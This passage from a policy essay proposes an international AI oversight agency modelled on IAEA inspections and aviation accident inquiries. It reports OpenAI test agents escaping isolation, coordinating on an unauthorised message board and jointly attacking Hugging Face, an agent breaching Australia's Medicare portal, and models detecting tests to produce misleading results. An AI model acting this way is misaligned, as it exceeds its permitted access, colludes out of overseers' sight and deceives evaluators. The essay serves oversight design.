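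The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. On 21 September it released a brief on the Hugging Face breach, ten weeks after the attack. Members promise to take no instructions from governments, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

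| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Five to eight years per round | About a year, with shorter updates | Three months for the first report |
| Independence | Authors write the chapters; governments can cut the summary | Authors decide | Members decide by "broad consensus" |
| Government ownership | Strong, through approval of each line | Weak, through nominated advisers | Moderate, through appointment of members |

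The panel's independence has limits. It covers only non-military AI and relies on voluntary contributions, which have so far come from Germany, Japan, Spain and the philanthropic Omidyar Network Fund. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate in the session that opens in 2027. Because Bengio leads both assessments, agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

The panel's consensus rule is a more serious problem for early warning. Ressa said the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This protects the panel from charges of alarmism, but it could leave out a danger that a quarter of the members take seriously. Britain had asked the members to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and to publish it. The report's disclaimer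 does not specify how many of the 40 members make a broad consensus. If the panel published any view that at least five members hold, readers could tell whether experts dismiss a risk or disagree about it.

The agency should use different procedures for testing standards and for findings about particular models. Governments should approve a standard line by line, because they will have to apply it. That process would ruin a finding, so the evaluators should write findings themselves, and the developer should be able to correct only errors of fact.

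### From declaration to inspection

A state declares the design of each of its nuclear plants to the IAEA and sends regular accounts of the material there. Inspectors compare those accounts with the plant's records, count and weigh the items, and take samples for laboratories to analyse. They also fit seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved material between visits. For plutonium that could go straight into a weapon, the goal is to detect the loss of 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb, within about a month.

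If the figures don't match, the staff ask the state for an explanation and, if necessary, for access to other places. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol must normally admit the staff on 24 hours' notice. Most discrepancies have innocent causes, and the Director General takes only unresolved ones to the board for a decision.

A decision can take years when a state does not cooperate. In February 2019, IAEA inspectors took samples at an undeclared site near Tehran, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium. The IAEA told its board that November. The board repeatedly passed resolutions asking Iran to explain, but did not find it in breach until June 2025, more than six years after the sampling.

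An AI agency could follow the same steps more quickly. A developer would declare each model above the reporting threshold and report where the model was trained, who was using it and what the developer's tests had found. Evaluators would compare this with the data centre's records and repeat some of the tests. They could also compute a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, to confirm that the developer was using the version they had tested. Because a developer can start using a model internally on the day training ends, it should send its first declaration before then.

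What evaluators can learn from a test depends on their access to the model. With ordinary access, they type in requests and read the answers, so if the model refuses, they learn little about what it could do. With deeper access, they can test a version without its safeguards, read its intermediate reasoning and examine records of what it did on the company's own systems. Those records matter because, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports, leading models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and can produce misleading results.

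Evaluators can have deep access to a model without taking a copy of it. Under the Additional Protocol, a state may cover equipment or restrict a route to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. Similarly, an AI company could let evaluators work on its premises, on computers that the agency owns, and leave with their results but not the model's weights. If the company refused access that a test required, the agency should say in its report that it could not complete the test, because readers might otherwise assume that the model is safe.

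### What the national institutes have tested together

The agency could build on joint testing that governments have already done. Governments launched a network of AI institutes in November 2024 and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science about a year later. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, mainly to compare their methods.

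The second exercise, published in June 2025, tested two other downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards were somewhat weaker in most other languages than in English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Some of the testers had another AI model grade the answers, and found that people still needed to check the grades.

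In a third exercise, institutes tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. The United States did not take part. The institutes focused on test methods rather than ranking the models, so the results give little guidance about which agents are dangerous.

The American and British institutes went further by themselves in late 2024, when they tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The American evaluators found that o1 solved 45 per cent of a set of cyber tasks, compared with 35 per cent for the best earlier model they had tried. Later models have far surpassed those scores, but the exercise showed that two governments could examine the same unreleased model. But America and Britain were close allies, and the companies had volunteered. An American and a Chinese institute would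 find testing a model together much harder, which is a good reason to have an international team.

### No-blame inquiries and the Hugging Face breach

When a test misses a danger, the agency will have to find out why. Aviation has the best-developed method for this. The 1944 Chicago Convention, civil aviation's founding treaty, requires the country where a serious accident happens to open an inquiry. Under its Annex 13, the inquiry's only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and investigators do not assign blame or liability. The countries of the airline and the manufacturer may send representatives, who can ask the investigators to attach their comments to the final report. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and the final one, if possible, within a year.

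Prosecutors can run their own investigation, but they do not normally get the cockpit recordings or witness statements from the safety inquiry. Pilots and engineers therefore have less reason to hide their mistakes. The weakness is that the country leading the inquiry may have caused the accident. Iran led the inquiry into the Ukrainian airliner that its own forces shot down in January 2020, and took six months to send the flight recorders to France for analysis.

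The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, shows what such an inquiry could add. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the platform's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

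These reports came out 44 days after the attack ended, only two weeks later than a preliminary report under Annex 13 would have. The main gain from a formal inquiry would therefore be the authority to demand a company's internal records, which outside groups can examine only if the company lets them. Hugging Face, as the victim, could also take part in the inquiry.

A no-blame inquiry could also investigate several causes at once. The UN panel found that OpenAI's case involved neglect of basic cybersecurity practices, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A prosecutor might stop at the faulty isolation because it is easier to prove, but preventing a repeat would also require finding out why hundreds of agents joined in.

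Under aviation's rule, the United States would lead the inquiry because both companies are American, and it might want to protect its leading developer. The agency should therefore have the right to send an observer and publish its own comments. It should also require developers to keep records of what their agents do for at least a year, just as aircraft must carry flight recorders. The protection from blame should not cover anyone who destroys records or lies to investigators.

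### The delayed notice to Australia

OpenAI's review after the Hugging Face attack also found that in June, an internal agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent reached non-public files, including aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

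The delay in reporting the breach caused more anger than the damage did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until 10 September. It sent the notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff read it almost 36 hours later. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email was sent.

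Suppose an AI agency had existed with Australia and the United States as members, and developers had to report any unauthorised access within 72 hours of recording it. Under a consensus design, the head may pass on the report only if no board member objects, and the board meets on two weeks' notice. Under the other design, the head may inform the affected country at once and warn all members two days later, and the board reviews the decision afterwards.

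| Date in 2026 | What happened | Consensus design | Head may act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent enters the portal | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident | The 72 hours begin | The 72 hours begin |
| 15 August | – | OpenAI reports; the head calls a board meeting | OpenAI reports; the head telephones Australia |
| 17 August | – | – | The head warns all members |
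| 20 August | – | – | Australia confirms the weakness |
| 29 August | – | The United States asks for two weeks to check the facts | The board reviews the warning |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | Australia hears from OpenAI | – |
| 12 September | – | The board agrees to inform Australia | – |
| 15 September | Australia confirms the weakness | Australia confirms the weakness | – |

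The table assumes that Australia would need five days to confirm the weakness, as it did in September. If the head could act alone, Australia would learn of the breach 26 days earlier than it did. If the board had to decide by consensus, Australia would learn of it no sooner, because the board would not agree until two days after OpenAI's email.

However, the voting rule explains only part of the delay. The email came 83 days after the breach, and 54 of those days had passed by the date when OpenAI is known to have recorded the incident. Only better monitoring by the company could have shortened those 54 days. Without the 72-hour duty, the agency might have heard about the breach no earlier than Australia did, and the head's power would have been almost useless.

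OpenAI attributed the later delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That concern is reasonable, since a hasty report may be wrong. But Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that it was "better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that he also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. In November an Australian government review recommended mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026).

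A reporting duty also requires someone to receive the reports. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and to keep official contact points available at all times. AI agency members should do the same, so that a warning sent on a Saturday does not wait for office hours. They should also grade incidents by severity, as the nuclear industry does on a scale from 0 to 7. If the head sent every member an urgent warning about every minor intrusion, officials would soon stop reading the warnings.

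### Dissent and protected reporting

Quick findings will sometimes be wrong, and the evaluators who worked on them may know why. If they have an accepted way to disagree, they are less likely to stay silent or go to the press.

The chemical weapons organisation's investigation of an attack on Douma, Syria, in April 2018 shows the risk of leaving an inspector's dissent out of a report. In March 2019 its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two months later, someone leaked an internal paper in which one inspector argued that people had probably placed the gas cylinders by hand rather than dropped them from the air. Russia and Syria used the paper to attack the whole investigation. An inquiry in 2020 concluded that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. In 2023 a second team found that the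 Syrian air force had dropped the cylinders. If the first report had included the dissent and the team's answer, readers could have judged both from the start.

An AI agency should let anyone who worked on a test attach a signed dissent of up to two pages to the finding. The team would have to answer it in writing, and everyone who received the finding would also receive both texts. Governments could use a dissent as an excuse to reject findings they disliked, especially if it came from an employee they had lent to the agency and told to dissent. But a public answer would expose a poor argument, and managers could check whether one country's staff always dissented in its favour.

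Staff need a more private channel for reporting wrongdoing. In 2014 Anders Kompass, a senior UN human rights official, gave French authorities an internal report about soldiers who had sexually abused children in the Central African Republic. The UN suspended him the following year for disclosing it, then cleared him in January 2016, and he later resigned. His case suggests that rules against retaliation do little good if the managers who might retaliate also decide who deserves protection.

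The agency's staff should be able to report misconduct to an inspector whom the members appoint and the head cannot dismiss. If a manager demoted someone or refused to renew their contract within two years after they made a report, the manager would have to prove another reason for the decision. Staff who reported an immediate danger and got no answer within, say, seven days could go directly to the board.

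The same inspector could receive reports from employees of AI companies, but only national law can protect those employees' jobs. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, and members could agree to pass similar laws.

### Publication and AI tools from the companies

Publication by default means that the agency releases a document unless staff can justify keeping it secret. The World Bank adopted this approach in 2010, when it replaced a list of documents it would publish with a list of exceptions. People can appeal to outside experts if the Bank refuses their request. The IAEA usually restricts its reports on particular countries at first, but journalists often obtain them within hours, so mostly people without contacts in Vienna are left without access.

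The agency could publish every finding within 90 days unless it contained model weights, trade secrets, personal data or details that would help an attacker. Even then, the agency would publish the conclusion and the reason for withholding the rest. An outside reviewer would check a random sample of confidential documents each year and could order their release.

Evaluators will also want to use the companies' AI models to write test code, search records and grade thousands of answers. Refusing all such help would slow the agency down. But a confidential result typed into a company's chatbot passes through that company's computers, and the company could change or withdraw the model halfway through an investigation. The models' grades could also be biased. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models tended to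 rate their own text above other text that people judged equally good.

The agency should therefore do confidential work only with models that run on its own computers. It should never use a developer's model to grade that developer's products or a rival's, and people should check a sample of the automated grades. Every report should name the AI tools the evaluators used, and the agency should pay the normal price for them. Downloadable models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so some analyses would take longer. Most downloadable models also come from companies that the agency may oversee, but those companies can't read what the agency types into a copy on its own computers.

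### Secrecy, speed and members' control

Critics may say that openness means little when the exceptions cover the most important information. If the agency announces that a model can attack electricity grids but keeps the test secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the test was any good. The World Health Organization had a similar problem during the 2009 flu pandemic, when it kept the names of its emergency advisers secret to shield them from lobbying. The secrecy encouraged suspicions that drug companies had influenced its decisions. An independent review found no evidence of this, but trust had already suffered.

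The agency can reduce the problem by naming the evaluators once the finding is out, describing the kind of test and reporting how often the model succeeded, without releasing the attack itself. A second team from another country's institute could repeat the test and publish whether it got the same result. The public would still have to trust two teams instead of checking the evidence, and no rule can change that while the details remain dangerous. Many details become safe to publish once someone has repaired the weakness, as happened with OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal.

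Governments are more likely to worry that a head who can act alone will escape their control. A mistaken warning could cut a company's value by billions before the board met, and a later vote would not undo the damage. The safest answer is to limit what the head can do alone. The head could inform and convene members but could not order a company to stop anything. The deputy for science would also have to sign each warning, which would lapse after 14 days unless the board renewed it. The board could withdraw a warning sooner by a simple majority, but would have to publish its reasons.

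Health emergencies suggest that letting an agency's head decide alone is useful but does not guarantee speed. The Director-General of the World Health Organization decides whether to declare an international emergency after hearing a committee of experts. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one over mpox although nine of the committee's members opposed it and six were in favour. In January 2020, when the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, he waited another week before declaring an emergency. In both cases member states knew who was responsible, whereas governments on a board that fails to reach consensus can blame one another for the delay.
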